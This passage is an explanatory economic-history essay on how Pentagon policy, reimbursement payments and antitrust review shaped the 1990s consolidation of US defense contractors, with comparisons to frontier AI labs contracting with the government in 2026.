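# The Consolidation of US Defense Contractors after the Cold War as a Precedent for AI Companies Allied with the State

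## The defense mergers of the 1990s and the question they raise about AI

During the 1990s most of the large American arms makers merged, and by the end of the decade five companies led the industry: Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. The Cold War had ended, the defense budget was falling, and the industry's main customer, the Pentagon, wanted fewer suppliers with fuller factories. (The administration has called the Pentagon, formally the US Department of Defense, the Department of War since 2025.) In 2026 some writers began comparing the five with the small group of companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence, because those companies now sell to the Pentagon too, and one has quarreled with it publicly.

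### How the Pentagon buys weapons

A company that contracts directly with the Pentagon for a whole system, such as a fighter aircraft, is called a prime contractor, or prime. The prime is responsible for the finished aircraft and hires subcontractors for the radar, the landing gear and thousands of smaller parts. Large firms are often the prime on one program and a subcontractor to a rival on another.

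The primes have only one serious customer, the Pentagon, for most of what they make. Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. A firm that builds bombers can't sell them elsewhere if it dislikes the price, so the Pentagon can press it on terms. *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* (Carril and Duggan 2018) points out that the government, unlike most large buyers, also regulates the industry it buys from. It writes the purchasing rules, and the Pentagon advises the antitrust agencies on whether its own suppliers may merge. But when only one firm can build a product, the Pentagon has little to threaten it with, and the firm can press for better terms.

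For each contract, the Pentagon chooses whether to invite competing bids or negotiate with one firm (a sole-source award), and whether to pay on a fixed-price or cost-plus basis. Suppose a firm agrees to build a radar for $100 million and the work ends up costing $130 million. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm pays the extra $30 million, while under a cost-plus contract, the Pentagon repays the firm's allowed costs, including the overrun, and adds a fee. Cost-plus makes sense when nobody can predict what a new technology will cost, but it gives the firm much less reason to economize.

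The largest suppliers faced limited competition even before the mergers. In fiscal 1990, by Carril and Duggan's count, about 36% of the top five firms' contract actions (new awards and later changes to them) came from competitive bidding, compared with about 71% for all contractors.

### The dinner

On July 21, 1993, Les Aspin, President Bill Clinton's first secretary of defense, gave a dinner at the Pentagon for the heads of the big defense companies. Norman Augustine, who then ran the aerospace and missile firm Martin Marietta, described the evening on the radio thirty years later, in WBUR's *The last supper*. He recalled that 20 or 25 chief executives attended and none of them knew why they were there. Augustine happened to sit next to Aspin, so he asked him. Aspin told him that he would find out shortly and probably wouldn't like it.

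After the meal the guests moved to a small room with a screen. Aspin welcomed them, and his deputy, William Perry, did the rest of the talking. Perry put up a chart that listed kinds of military equipment, the number of companies making each, and the number the Pentagon expected to be able to keep in business. Augustine was startled enough to go back the next day and ask for a copy. By his account the chart had sixteen categories. The Pentagon thought it could afford three companies in one of them, two companies in six, and a single company in seven. (That makes fourteen; he didn't account for the other two.)

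The argument behind the chart was that the Pentagon was paying for factory capacity it no longer used. The defense budget fell by more than 15% between 1991 and 1996, according to WBUR, but a half-empty factory still has to be heated, staffed and maintained, and much of that overhead cost ends up in the price of whatever the factory does produce. An internal study that year had concluded that the country needed only two of its five fighter makers and one of its three bomber makers. Jacques Gansler, later the Pentagon's head of acquisition, gave those figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998).

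Aspin and Perry declined to say which firms should survive, leaving that to the companies and the market. Perry later said of the policy, "We will stand by and watch it happen." Augustine noticed that the other guests thought the warning applied to everyone but themselves. When a reporter asked him the next day what had happened, he called the dinner a last supper, and it became known by that name.

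Many legends have grown up around the evening. Augustine himself remembers it taking place in the fall. Mullins (2025) argues in *The Myths of the Last Supper* that the industry would have consolidated without that evening.

### The four large mergers

Carril and Duggan single out four of the hundreds of deals that remade the industry. For each, the table compares the partners' combined share of Pentagon contract dollars in fiscal 1990, before they merged, with the merged firm's share in fiscal 2000.

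| Merger | Year | Partners' combined share, 1990 | Merged firm's share, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northrop and Grumman | 1994 | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Lockheed and Martin Marietta | 1995 | 5.7% | 11.4% |
| Boeing and McDonnell Douglas | 1997 | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| Raytheon, Hughes Aircraft and the defense business of Texas Instruments | 1997 | 5.8% (without Texas Instruments, which was outside the top twenty) | 5.0% |

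Two of the four merged companies ended the decade with a smaller share than their parts had held at the start. In a shrinking market, companies merged partly to survive, and merging did not guarantee growth. Lockheed Martin is the exception, and the table understates how many acquisitions it involved. Augustine, who went on to run the merged company, counts about seventeen organizations that went into it, including General Electric's aerospace business. The company also took over General Dynamics' Fort Worth aircraft business. General Dynamics, the only one of the five companies not created by these mergers, sold off much of its business, and its share fell from 4.8% to 3.2%. A fifth deal, between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, collapsed in 1998 when the government opposed it.

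### Fifty-one firms into five, or 22 percent into 31

The usual measure of consolidation is the number of aerospace and defense prime contractors, which fell by about 90%, from 51 to 5, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). Carril and Duggan found a much milder change in the share of contract dollars going to the five largest suppliers, which rose from 21.7% in 1990 to 31.3% in 2000. Other suppliers still received more than two-thirds of the money in 2000.

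The discrepancy comes mostly from how people arrived at the 51. The Pentagon's footnote leads to the federal Aerospace Commission, which printed a family tree of the industry in its November 2002 report. The tree starts from the five survivors and works back through the businesses they had absorbed since 1980. Many of these were never independent companies, such as IBM's federal systems unit and the defense arms of Chrysler and Westinghouse. The tree also includes Cessna and Gulfstream, which are best known for private aircraft. This method always produces a tree that ends in five companies, and it leaves out every supplier that the five had not bought. United Technologies and General Electric were still among the ten largest Pentagon contractors in 2000.

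The figure of 51 is also older than the commission. Air & Space Forces Magazine was already using it in 1998 for companies that had merged over the previous fourteen years. But its count included major subcontractors as well as prime contractors, and its final five included Litton instead of General Dynamics. The magazine's later article *What's Left of the Defense Industry* starts from roughly 75 companies in 1980. In every version, an industry of many companies shrank to a few, but the exact figure isn't reliable enough to support more than that.

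The dollar share has the opposite fault, because it divides the top five's revenue by everything the Pentagon buys under contract, including fuel, barracks, cleaning and computer support as well as missiles. A merger between aircraft makers has little effect on the market for fuel. The starting point is solid, since the Department of Defense put the top five's share of contract awards at 21.4% in fiscal 1988 and 22.3% in 1989, so 1990 was not an unusual year. A large part of the rise came directly from combining companies in the four mergers. The 1990 shares of all the partners in the table, plus General Dynamics, add up to 27.7%, which accounts for about six of the ten points even if no company had won any extra contracts.

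A Pentagon official can't use either figure to work out how many firms could bid for the next missile. That requires counting the firms for each type of weapon separately, as the Pentagon did in its 2022 report.

| Type of weapon | US suppliers, 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
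| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tactical wheeled vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategic missiles | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Most of the consolidation had happened by 1998, and it was less drastic than Perry's chart had implied. The chart projected a single maker in seven categories. By 2020, the Pentagon's table showed a single maker in only one, tracked combat vehicles, though the two sets of categories don't match exactly.

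Even these counts depend on how the categories are defined. Acquisition Talk's *What's missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* (2022) calls it almost comical that the Pentagon counted only "expendable" launch vehicles, which excludes SpaceX, whose reusable rockets had made the older kind look obsolete. The aircraft row also omits General Atomics and Kratos, which build high-performance drones. A list of today's suppliers can miss a firm that is about to enter the market, and when technology moves quickly, that firm may be the most important one to know about.

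Economists avoid some of this by using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's market share. One seller gives an HHI of 1, five equal sellers give 0.2, and a market of many small firms comes out near 0. Carril and Duggan computed it for 97 categories of goods and services. Most categories barely changed between 1984 and 1992, but many became substantially more concentrated between 1992 and 2000, especially the large ones. Because the consolidation was uneven, a single figure for the whole industry doesn't show where it happened.

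### The comparison with AI companies

Worry about this kind of arrangement predates the mergers. President Dwight Eisenhower warned against the unwarranted influence of a "military-industrial complex" in his 1961 farewell address. President Joe Biden warned of a "tech-industrial complex" in his own farewell address in January 2025.

An oligopoly is a market in which a few sellers make most of the sales. In a state-aligned oligopoly, those firms and a government depend on each other, and the firms share in the government's decisions. The five prime defense contractors are the standard American example. In AI, the candidates are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the American group, with xAI and Meta competing behind them. This group is about as small as the group of prime contractors, but not because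 of a wave of mergers.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) directly links the defense contractors to the AI companies. It begins with the 1993 dinner and ends with the Pentagon contracts of all five AI developers and Microsoft. In its account, the technology companies themselves remade defense contracting and then gained access to the money.

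In *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, Dubach (2026) expects the influence to run the other way, with defense money remaking the labs. The essay appeared on March 1, 2026, two days after President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to lift its bans on using its model for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On the day of the order, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Dubach thinks economics will matter more in the end than the ethical dispute that most coverage focused on, and that the labs will come to depend on the Pentagon as the prime contractors did, only faster.

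He proposes a different mechanism from the mergers of the 1990s. A lab that wants classified business has to build separate facilities and hire people with security clearances, which take 243 days on average to process. The first lab to do this gets a lead that rivals will struggle to close, and once its models are inside classified systems, replacing them is slow and expensive. The labs also burn billions of dollars a year, and multi-year government contracts offer them steadier income than consumers do. More of that income is becoming available, as the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, after an AI budget of $1.8 billion the year before.

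Dubach's account is plausible but so far mostly a forecast. By his figures, government contracts bring in 92.5% of Lockheed Martin's revenue, about 5% of OpenAI's and 2% of Anthropic's. He also says that 51 prime contractors consolidated into five within four years, but the commission's family tree covers two decades, so the precedent was slower than his essay suggests. Dubach is more confident about the direction than the timing, which seems right.

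The chart shown at Aspin's dinner could frighten the guests largely because they had almost nowhere else to sell. An AI company with hundreds of millions of private customers depends less on the government, at least for now. The questions are what the United States gained and gave up by relying on so few arms makers, how much influence those firms acquired over the government, and whether any of this would hold for suppliers that could do without the Pentagon's business.

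## How the Pentagon encouraged, paid for and finally stopped mergers

On July 21, 1993, the day of Aspin's dinner, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, John Deutch, issued a memo that let merged defense companies bill the government for part of the cost of combining their operations. Mullins writes that Perry mentioned the offer at the dinner. The Pentagon didn't announce the memo, so few people outside the industry heard of it.

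### The Deutch memo

Companies that merge spend money on closing plants, moving machinery and staff, and severance pay. The Pentagon had always paid its share of these restructuring costs when a single contractor reorganized. It refused to pay them only on cost-plus and similar contracts that a company had taken over from another in a merger. The reasoning was that the government shouldn't pay more for its contracts merely because they had changed hands, as David Cooper told a Senate subcommittee in *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1997). Cooper was an official at the General Accounting Office (GAO, since renamed the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal spending for Congress.

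Deutch dropped the refusal for mergers that a contracting officer expected to lower the Pentagon's overall costs or preserve a critical defense capability. Companies still couldn't bill the Pentagon for the legal and consulting fees of the merger itself.

The industry had asked the Pentagon to help pay for mergers. According to *Merger Mania* (Korb 1996), the chief executives of Martin Marietta, Lockheed, Loral and Hughes had pressed Perry for this help, and GAO also reported in 1995 that the policy change came after several major contractors approached the Pentagon. Augustine, one of the four, says he didn't know what the dinner was for. Both accounts can be true, but the dinner looks less like an ultimatum given that some of the companies had already been asking for help with the costs.

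Deutch called his memo a clarification of existing rules. According to Korb, hardly anyone agreed. A month earlier, the Pentagon's own contract managers had told Deutch that they had always disallowed such costs. Under President George H. W. Bush, they had refused Hughes's request for $112 million after it bought General Dynamics' missile business. Even the industry's trade association, which liked the memo, called it an important policy change and asked the Pentagon to publish it. Congress learned of the memo by accident nine months after Deutch wrote it, when Martin Marietta tried to recover about $60 million of the $208 million it had paid for General Dynamics' space division. By August 1997, the Pentagon had paid $121.4 million toward the Hughes restructuring it had once refused to fund.

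### "Payoffs for layoffs"

Critics in Congress called the payments "payoffs for layoffs." According to Multinational Monitor, Senator Tom Harkin and Representative Bernie Sanders led the campaign against the payments, and the House voted overwhelmingly to ban them, but the Senate blocked the ban.

Korb, writing for the Brookings Institution, argued that the companies didn't need the money. Northrop and Martin Marietta had bid against each other for Grumman until the price was nearly 40% above its market value, which they wouldn't have done if the deal only made sense with a subsidy. Any payment from the Pentagon would let buyers bid a little more, so it would end up with the shareholders of the company being sold. Korb reported that Lockheed Martin alone expected at least $1 billion from the Pentagon.

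The slogan was only partly right about where the money went. The seven mergers in GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1998) eliminated about 18,000 jobs, but only about $115 million of the $1.2 billion the companies spent on restructuring went to severance and other costs of cutting staff. Moving and disposing of plants and equipment cost far more. The savings, however, depended heavily on layoffs. United Defense, a joint venture of FMC's and Harsco's armored-vehicle businesses, based its official savings estimate entirely on layoffs.

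The sums were also smaller than the dispute suggested. By September 1996 the Pentagon had paid $179.2 million in restructuring costs, and its auditors calculated that only $18 million, about 10%, resulted from Deutch's memo. The Pentagon would have paid the rest under the old rule, which excluded only the transferred contracts. Cooper warned that the proportion could differ for later mergers. As for Lockheed Martin's billion dollars, the Pentagon's share of the projected costs was $405.9 million, of which it had paid $49.7 million by the end of 1997.

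Congress allowed the payments but attached conditions. From 1994, a senior Pentagon official had to certify, based on audited figures, that a merger should save the Pentagon more than it cost. But the Pentagon planned to pay costs up to the full projected savings, so the government could end up saving almost nothing. In 1996 Congress therefore required projected savings of at least twice the costs, except for mergers that preserved a critical capability, where savings only had to exceed costs. The rule applied to mergers after September 30, 1996, and Congress made it permanent a year later. The mergers that created Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman had already gone through under the looser test.

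### A plant closure in Binghamton

In December 1994 Hughes bought CAE-Link, a maker of flight simulators, and then closed most of its operations in Binghamton, New York, cutting 548 jobs. GAO's *Defense Contractor Restructuring* (1998) gives the figures. The units Hughes planned to combine had cost $195.3 million to run in the year before the restructuring. Hughes projected costs of $161.9 million for the first year afterwards and $150.8 million for each of the next four. It therefore expected to save $33.4 million in the first year and $44.5 million a year after that, or $211.4 million over five years.

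Hughes had other customers, so the Pentagon had only a share of the savings and costs. Its share of the projected savings was $148.1 million and its share of the costs was $35 million, for a projected net saving of $113.1 million.

Hughes couldn't bill the Pentagon for its restructuring costs right away. A contractor had to keep such costs in separate accounts until auditors had checked its proposal and the Pentagon had certified the savings. It could then charge the costs to its contracts, generally over five years.

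The savings reached the Pentagon more slowly, through the overhead rate. If a company adds 50 cents of overhead to every dollar of direct work, such as engineering hours and materials, a contract with $10 million of direct work costs $15 million before profit. If closing a plant cuts the rate to 45 cents, the same contract costs $14.5 million. Under a cost-plus contract, the Pentagon gains as soon as the company's actual costs fall, but if the price is fixed it has to wait for the next contract, and gains then only if the company has lowered its rate.

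According to GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998), savings from a merger took an average of about 21 months after its announcement to appear in the company's rates. During those months the Pentagon awarded the merging companies more than 600 fixed-price contracts and modifications, worth about $3.9 billion. It could have protected itself with a reopener clause, which lets the buyer reduce the price once the savings are known. Auditors repeatedly recommended the clause, but contracting officers rarely used it. One officer who used it, on a $48.5 million howitzer contract for a foreign customer, recovered $1.8 million from United Defense.

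By the end of 1997 the Pentagon had paid $13.8 million toward the Hughes and CAE-Link restructuring and estimated its savings at $37.3 million.

### Costs against savings

The table gives the Pentagon's share of costs and savings for all seven mergers, in millions of dollars. The last two columns run to August or December 1997, depending on the merger.

| Merger | Projected costs | Projected savings | Costs paid | Estimated savings so far |
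|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed and Martin Marietta | 405.9 | 2,675.8 | 49.7 | 1,406.6 |
| Martin Marietta and General Electric's aerospace business | 156.3 | 305.4 | 71.9 | 198.2 |
| Hughes and General Dynamics' missile business | 132.5 | 505.8 | 121.4 | 505.8 |
| Martin Marietta and General Dynamics' space business | 50.7 | 139.6 | 26.4 | 163.7 |
| Northrop, Grumman and Vought | 46.7 | 263.4 | 17.5 | 113.0 |
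| Hughes and CAE-Link | 35.0 | 148.1 | 13.8 | 37.3 |
| United Defense | 29.1 | 79.7 | 14.0 | 37.6 |
| Total | 856.2 | 4,117.8 | 314.7 | 2,462.2 |

The projected savings were a little under five times the projected spending. This is a fairer ratio than the nearly eight to one given by savings of $2.5 billion for $315 million, because the companies recovered their costs over several years and much of the bill was still to come. More than half of the savings come from a single merger, Lockheed and Martin Marietta.

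Every figure in the savings columns is an estimate based on data the companies supplied. A company's accounts record what it spent on closing a plant, but not what it would have spent if the plant had stayed open. Lockheed Martin credited the merger with eliminating 1,153 support jobs at its missile and space business in 1995, although Lockheed had already planned to shrink that business's workforce by 849 that year. GAO thought this could have inflated the savings by $170 million. A further $489 million of the estimated savings came from better working practices, some of which had begun before the merger.

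Companies projected the largest savings when they were seeking government support. When FMC and Harsco asked the Army for support in late 1992, they projected net savings of more than $10 for every dollar of restructuring costs. When the Pentagon certified the deal in 1995, the figure was $1.49, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Restructuring* (1996). Part of the drop came from different methods. The companies had counted eight years of savings, adjusted for inflation, while the certified figure covered five years without the adjustment. The companies had also included extra foreign sales in their projection.

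GAO was satisfied that restructuring had lowered the companies' operating costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, but it couldn't trace the savings to the prices of particular weapons. The Army paid $16,800 for each TOW antitank missile before Hughes took over General Dynamics' missile business and $15,677 afterwards, a drop of almost 7%. The next year the price rose to $19,498 because materials and a subcontract had become more expensive. Closing Grumman's headquarters cut the overhead rate on the B-2 bomber by about 1%, but the rate still rose sharply because the Pentagon was buying fewer bombers. The savings were probably real but small compared with the other influences on a weapon's price.

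### The Pentagon's voice in merger review

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue to block a merger that would harm competition. The Pentagon can't approve or forbid a merger itself, but it advises the two agencies. *The Changing Shape of the Defense Industry and Implications for Defense Acquisitions* (Greenfield and Brady, 2008) describes how it began to do so more actively during the 1990s.

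*An Empirical Analysis of the Patterns in Defense Industry Consolidation* (Hensel, 2007) explains why the Pentagon's advice counts for more than an ordinary customer's would. If two washing machine makers want to merge, the antitrust agencies can ask whether shops would turn to foreign brands or whether a new company would enter the market. In defense, security rules exclude many foreign arms makers and new American ones struggle with the contracting system, so the agencies are left with the views of the main buyer.

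For several years the Pentagon, the industry's main buyer, favored mergers. When it had doubts about one, it tended to look for a remedy that would let it proceed. In 1997 Raytheon wanted to buy both Hughes Aircraft and the defense business of Texas Instruments. Hughes and Raytheon had been competing for missile contracts, and Paul Kaminski, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that their rivalry had cut Hughes' original price by 70%. The Justice Department allowed both purchases after Raytheon agreed to sell certain divisions.

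Officials could also intervene informally. In April 1996 the head of McDonnell Douglas announced that his company would stop buying fighter parts from Loral once Lockheed Martin owned Loral. Kaminski wrote back that if Loral offered the best product, McDonnell Douglas should keep buying it.

### Why Lockheed Martin couldn't buy Northrop Grumman

By 1998 the government had allowed Lockheed to merge with Martin Marietta and Boeing to merge with McDonnell Douglas. Then it opposed Lockheed Martin's $11.6 billion purchase of Northrop Grumman, the largest acquisition the Justice Department had ever challenged. Defense Secretary William Cohen supported the challenge.

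The government argued that the merger would reduce competition in several fields, including radar, sonar and electronic warfare. It didn't necessarily object to the size of the merged company. Gansler, who had succeeded Kaminski, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the time to stop was when a merger would reduce two competitors to one. This merger didn't obviously do that among companies that build complete aircraft, but some of the equipment inside the aircraft had fewer suppliers. A Pentagon chart printed in the magazine covers seven companies and shows only two with a proven ability to build airborne early-warning radars, and two for one type of missile countermeasure.

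The merger would also have given Lockheed Martin control of an electronics supplier that Boeing relied on for its planes. Lockheed Martin could then have withheld parts from a rival, or chosen its own radar for its own aircraft and left independent makers without a buyer. The company replied that the Pentagon could watch how it chose its suppliers, and noted that the computers in its F-16 came from Raytheon. But Augustine himself had warned in a 1996 speech that large defense companies might shut out independent makers of components, and said the government should be more worried about it.

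The government asked Lockheed Martin to sell some of its electronics businesses, and the company refused. In July 1998, two months before the trial, the companies called off the deal.

Gansler denied that the policy had changed. Greenfield and Brady also think the Pentagon may have been applying the same policy to a new situation, since it had always said that it would support mergers only as long as they made sense. Each merger reduced the remaining competition, so the last in a series can do the most damage even if it isn't the biggest. Opinion inside the Pentagon had been divided, though. As late as September 1997, the Navy thought that buying Northrop Grumman would help Lockheed Martin compete with Boeing for the next fighter.

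Officials were now also working to create competition. In May 1998 the Navy postponed the bidding deadline for a new destroyer, the DD-21, because it didn't want to award the contract without competing bids. Government Executive's *The End of Merger Mania* (1998) describes officials "twisting arms" until the industry formed two teams, one pairing Ingalls Shipbuilding with Raytheon and the other Bath Iron Works with Lockheed Martin.

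The Pentagon kept paying for mergers after it had become less enthusiastic about them. In October 1998, three months after the Northrop Grumman deal collapsed, it certified two more for reimbursement, although Greenfield and Brady write that it stopped the payments that year.

Makers of solid rocket motors, which power missiles, later went through a similar sequence. In 2018 the government let Northrop Grumman buy Orbital ATK, one of the two main producers. When Lockheed Martin tried to buy the other, Aerojet Rocketdyne, the FTC sued, and Lockheed gave up in February 2022. *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake* (Clark, 2022) attributes the difference to the change of administration. That may be part of the reason, but the 2018 deal had also left Aerojet as the last independent supplier.

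### Did the Pentagon cause the mergers?

Clark states a strong version of the usual view, that the Pentagon "explicitly directed" the prime contractors to consolidate. The timing partly supports this. GAO's *Defense Industry Consolidation* (1994) counted four large defense mergers in the 16 months up to December 1993, then five in roughly the first seven months of 1994. Companies had heard that the Pentagon wanted fewer of them, had been offered money, and could expect the Pentagon to speak in their favor to the antitrust agencies.

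But several of the deals came too early to be a response. Hughes bought General Dynamics' missile business in 1992, and Martin Marietta agreed to buy General Electric's aerospace division that November, eight months before the dinner. Also in 1992, Donald Yockey, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told defense executives that mergers were inevitable and that the Pentagon wouldn't choose the survivors. Perry told his guests nearly the same thing a year later.

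The payments probably did not cause the mergers. Eighteen million dollars over three years was too little to sway an industry whose mergers, by Korb's figures, were worth $14.2 billion in 1993 alone, though companies may have acted on the much larger sums they hoped to receive. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, was among the fiercest critics of the payments, yet she called the idea that they affected companies' decisions to merge "simply ludicrous" in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before Senate Armed Services Subcommittee*.

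Three statistical studies have tried to separate policy from other causes. Hensel compared yearly defense mergers from 1992 to 2004 with mergers in the whole economy and with Pentagon spending. Correlations range from −1, when two series move in exactly opposite directions, to 1, when they move exactly together. The number of defense deals correlated at 0.65 with the number of all American mergers and at −0.61 with the previous year's spending on weapons and equipment. For the dollar value of the deals, the figures were 0.94 and −0.39. Hensel concluded that falling defense budgets mattered less than the general merger boom.

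This seems too strong. Judged by the number of deals, the two influences are about equal. The 0.94 correlation could come mostly from one shared spike, since the data cover only 13 years and both series shot up in 2000 and collapsed in 2001. The large defense mergers were over by 2000. The earlier years in Hensel's data are more useful. The number of defense deals fell in 1993, 1994 and 1995, then doubled in 1996, when mergers across the economy jumped by two-thirds. The dinner didn't set off a rush of deals, although some of the 1994 deals were very big.

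Greenfield and Brady tested whether the Pentagon's policy affected the share of its contract dollars going to the top four firms, which rose from about 18.5% in 1990 to 28.1% in 1999. Their regression covered 1962 to 2006 and included a marker for 1993 to 1997, when the Pentagon was promoting consolidation. It also accounted for the previous year's share, the defense budget, the number of mergers in the whole economy, and a long-term trend. The top four's share tended to be larger when defense budgets were smaller and when there were more mergers across the economy, though the evidence for each was only moderate. The estimated effect of the policy was not statistically significant.

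Policy may still have had an effect. The estimate for the policy years was positive, at about 0.8 percentage points a year. If that estimate is right and each year's effect partly carries over into the next, as the model assumes, policy added about two points over the five years, roughly a fifth of the actual rise. The margin of error runs from below zero to about six points. The method can't separate the causes well because there were only five policy years, and budgets fell in most of them while mergers rose in all of them.

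Brady and Greenfield (2010), in *Competing Explanations of U.S. Defense Industry Consolidation in the 1990s*, looked for structural breaks, the points at which a series of figures starts to behave differently. They found breaks in the defense data in the early 1980s and throughout the 1990s, roughly matching changes in the wider economy, and concluded that the industry would have consolidated with or without the Pentagon's approval. Breaks are good evidence of when the industry changed, but if the economy and the Pentagon both encouraged consolidation in the same years, the breaks can't show which had the greater effect.

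Mullins relies more on history than on statistics and starts with the suppliers. A 1989 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that the number of companies supplying key defense sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987. Defense budgets were high in those years, so a shortage of Pentagon money can't explain the fall. Mullins blames foreign competition and the decline of American manufacturing, which also left the surviving companies more dependent on defense and deeper in debt.

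These figures show an industry already in trouble, but they mostly cover suppliers leaving defense work, such as valve makers, rather than mergers between large contractors, such as aircraft builders. The top four companies' share of contracts in 1990 was barely above its average for the previous three decades, so the losses among suppliers hadn't yet made the top tier more concentrated. The mergers of the 1990s later increased that concentration.

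Mullins also concedes that the Pentagon may have sped up the mergers and helped some of them avoid antitrust challenges they deserved. Policy probably mattered most here, but the statistical studies can't isolate its effect, because a merger that regulators allowed looks the same in the data whether or not the Pentagon supported it. So the companies had strong reasons of their own to merge, and the Pentagon's money added little, but its consent mattered a great deal. After it withdrew that consent in 1998, an $11.6 billion deal fell through within months.

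Perry wasn't pleased with the result. He had wanted a leaner industry that would hold down the cost of weapons. "What we got was… few large companies and less effective competition," he told reporters years later, according to ExecutiveBiz. He suggested that the Pentagon should perhaps say more explicitly that there had been enough consolidation.

### A shrinking market and an expensive one

The defense companies merged because the Pentagon was buying less. Demand for AI is growing fast, but there are few leading labs because training a frontier model takes chips and data centers that cost billions of dollars, and few companies can keep paying for them. In both industries, a large fixed cost leaves room for only a few firms. Deutch could argue that the Pentagon was already paying for half-empty factories and would get some of its money back when they closed, but AI labs are short of computing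 capacity, so a merger between two of them would offer the Pentagon nothing like the savings from Binghamton.

No US policy of paying AI labs to merge, or of telling them that there are too many labs, has come to light. Deutch's memo was not public for nine months, so such a policy may still exist. The nearest thing is Trump's February 2026 order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology, which left them with fewer labs to buy from, though it was a punishment for one company and not a plan for the industry. If two labs proposed to merge, the Pentagon could still give the antitrust agencies its opinion, but only as one customer among millions.

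## What fewer bidders did to contracts and prices

The Pentagon supported most of the mergers because it expected the savings from factories running closer to capacity to exceed the cost of losing a few bidders. Nobody could be sure of that in advance, because having only one buyer changes how prices form, and so does losing most of the sellers.

### One buyer and fewer sellers

Suppose the Pentagon wants a new radar but would keep its old one rather than pay more than $150 million. Firm A could build the radar for $100 million, firm B for $110 million and firm C for $125 million. If all three bid, A wins by offering slightly less than $110 million, since B would lose money at that price. The Pentagon doesn't need to know A's costs, because competition from B keeps the price down. The firms also have reason to bid low because a losing firm may have to close its production line.

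If A and B merge, only C's bid limits the price, so the merged firm can charge almost $125 million. If it then closes one of its two factories and cuts its cost to $90 million, it can keep the whole saving because C's costs haven't changed.

If C then leaves the industry, any price between $90 million and $150 million is better for both sides than no deal. Economists call this a bilateral monopoly. Their theory gives only the range, and the two sides settle the price by bargaining. If they split the $60 million gain equally, the price is $120 million. If the Pentagon wins three-quarters of the gain, it pays $105 million, less than it paid when three firms were bidding. So a merger can raise or lower the price, depending on how much it saves and who bargains better.

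Each side's bargaining strength depends on what it would have without a deal. The firm would have an idle factory, and the Pentagon would have an old radar or none. Bargaining strength also depends on information, because an official who doesn't know the firm's costs can't tell whether $120 million is a good price. The White House's *Strengthening the United States’ Defense Industrial Base* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, notes that many defense goods have a single seller and a single customer, and therefore no meaningful market price.

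A powerful buyer also creates what economists call the hold-up problem. Once a firm has paid for machinery that can only make a particular radar, the Pentagon can reopen the terms and demand a lower price. Because firms can foresee this, some will decide not to buy the machinery. If the Pentagon always used its power this way, it might get cheap radars for a while and then find that too few factories could make them.

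### Separating the mergers from everything else

Carril and Duggan tested the effect of the mergers on the Pentagon's own contract records, in the version of their study published in 2020. They used 4.3 million contract actions from fiscal 1985 to 2001, which cover nearly every unclassified contract of at least $25,000. They grouped these into their 97 categories, or markets, such as aircraft, guided missiles and fuel, with an HHI for each year. Their basic equation is:

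outcome = usual level for that market + effect of that year + β × HHI + unexplained remainder

The outcome might be the share of a market's dollars that the Pentagon awarded without competition. The usual level accounts for permanent differences between markets, and the year's effect accounts for changes that affected every market at once, such as new purchasing rules. β is the change in the outcome for each one-unit increase in HHI.

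HHI also changes for reasons unrelated to mergers. If one firm invents a much better way to make helmets, it will win most of the helmet contracts, and the Pentagon may stop asking anyone else to bid. The invention would then have raised both concentration and uncompeted awards. Carril and Duggan therefore used only the rise in HHI that each merger would have produced on its own. If two firms with market shares *a* and *b* merge and nothing else changes, HHI rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*², or 2*ab*, which is large only if both firms had large shares of the same market.

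The table shows the calculation for Lockheed and Martin Marietta, using their average shares in the three years before they merged.

| Market | Lockheed | Martin Marietta | Predicted rise in HHI | Actual rise in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons other than missiles | 0.02% | 20.68% | 0.0001 | 0.006 |
| Guided missiles | 21.62% | 4.86% | 0.021 | 0.04 |
| Research and development | 10.56% | 8.95% | 0.019 | 0.03 |

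Martin Marietta made a fifth of the sales in the weapons market, but Lockheed made almost none, so their merger removed no real competitor there, although it did remove one in missiles and research. If having fewer bidders changes how the Pentagon buys, missile and research contracts should have changed much more after the merger than weapons contracts did.

Carril and Duggan added up these predictions for the four large mergers. On average, concentration rose a little more than predicted, so other firms don't seem to have entered to replace the bidders that the mergers eliminated.

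### Less bidding and more cost-plus contracts

Carril and Duggan estimate β at 3.41 for the share of dollars awarded without competition or on a single bid. If two firms with 10% of a market each merged, HHI would rise by 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. The share of dollars awarded this way would then rise by 0.02 × 3.41, or about 7 percentage points, from its average of 42% to about 49%. Most of the estimated increase came from contracts that the Pentagon awarded without inviting bids.

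For the share of dollars in fixed-price contracts, β is −2.56, so the same merger would move about 5% of the market's dollars from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts. Cost-plus contracts made up about 15% of dollars on average, so their share would grow by a third.

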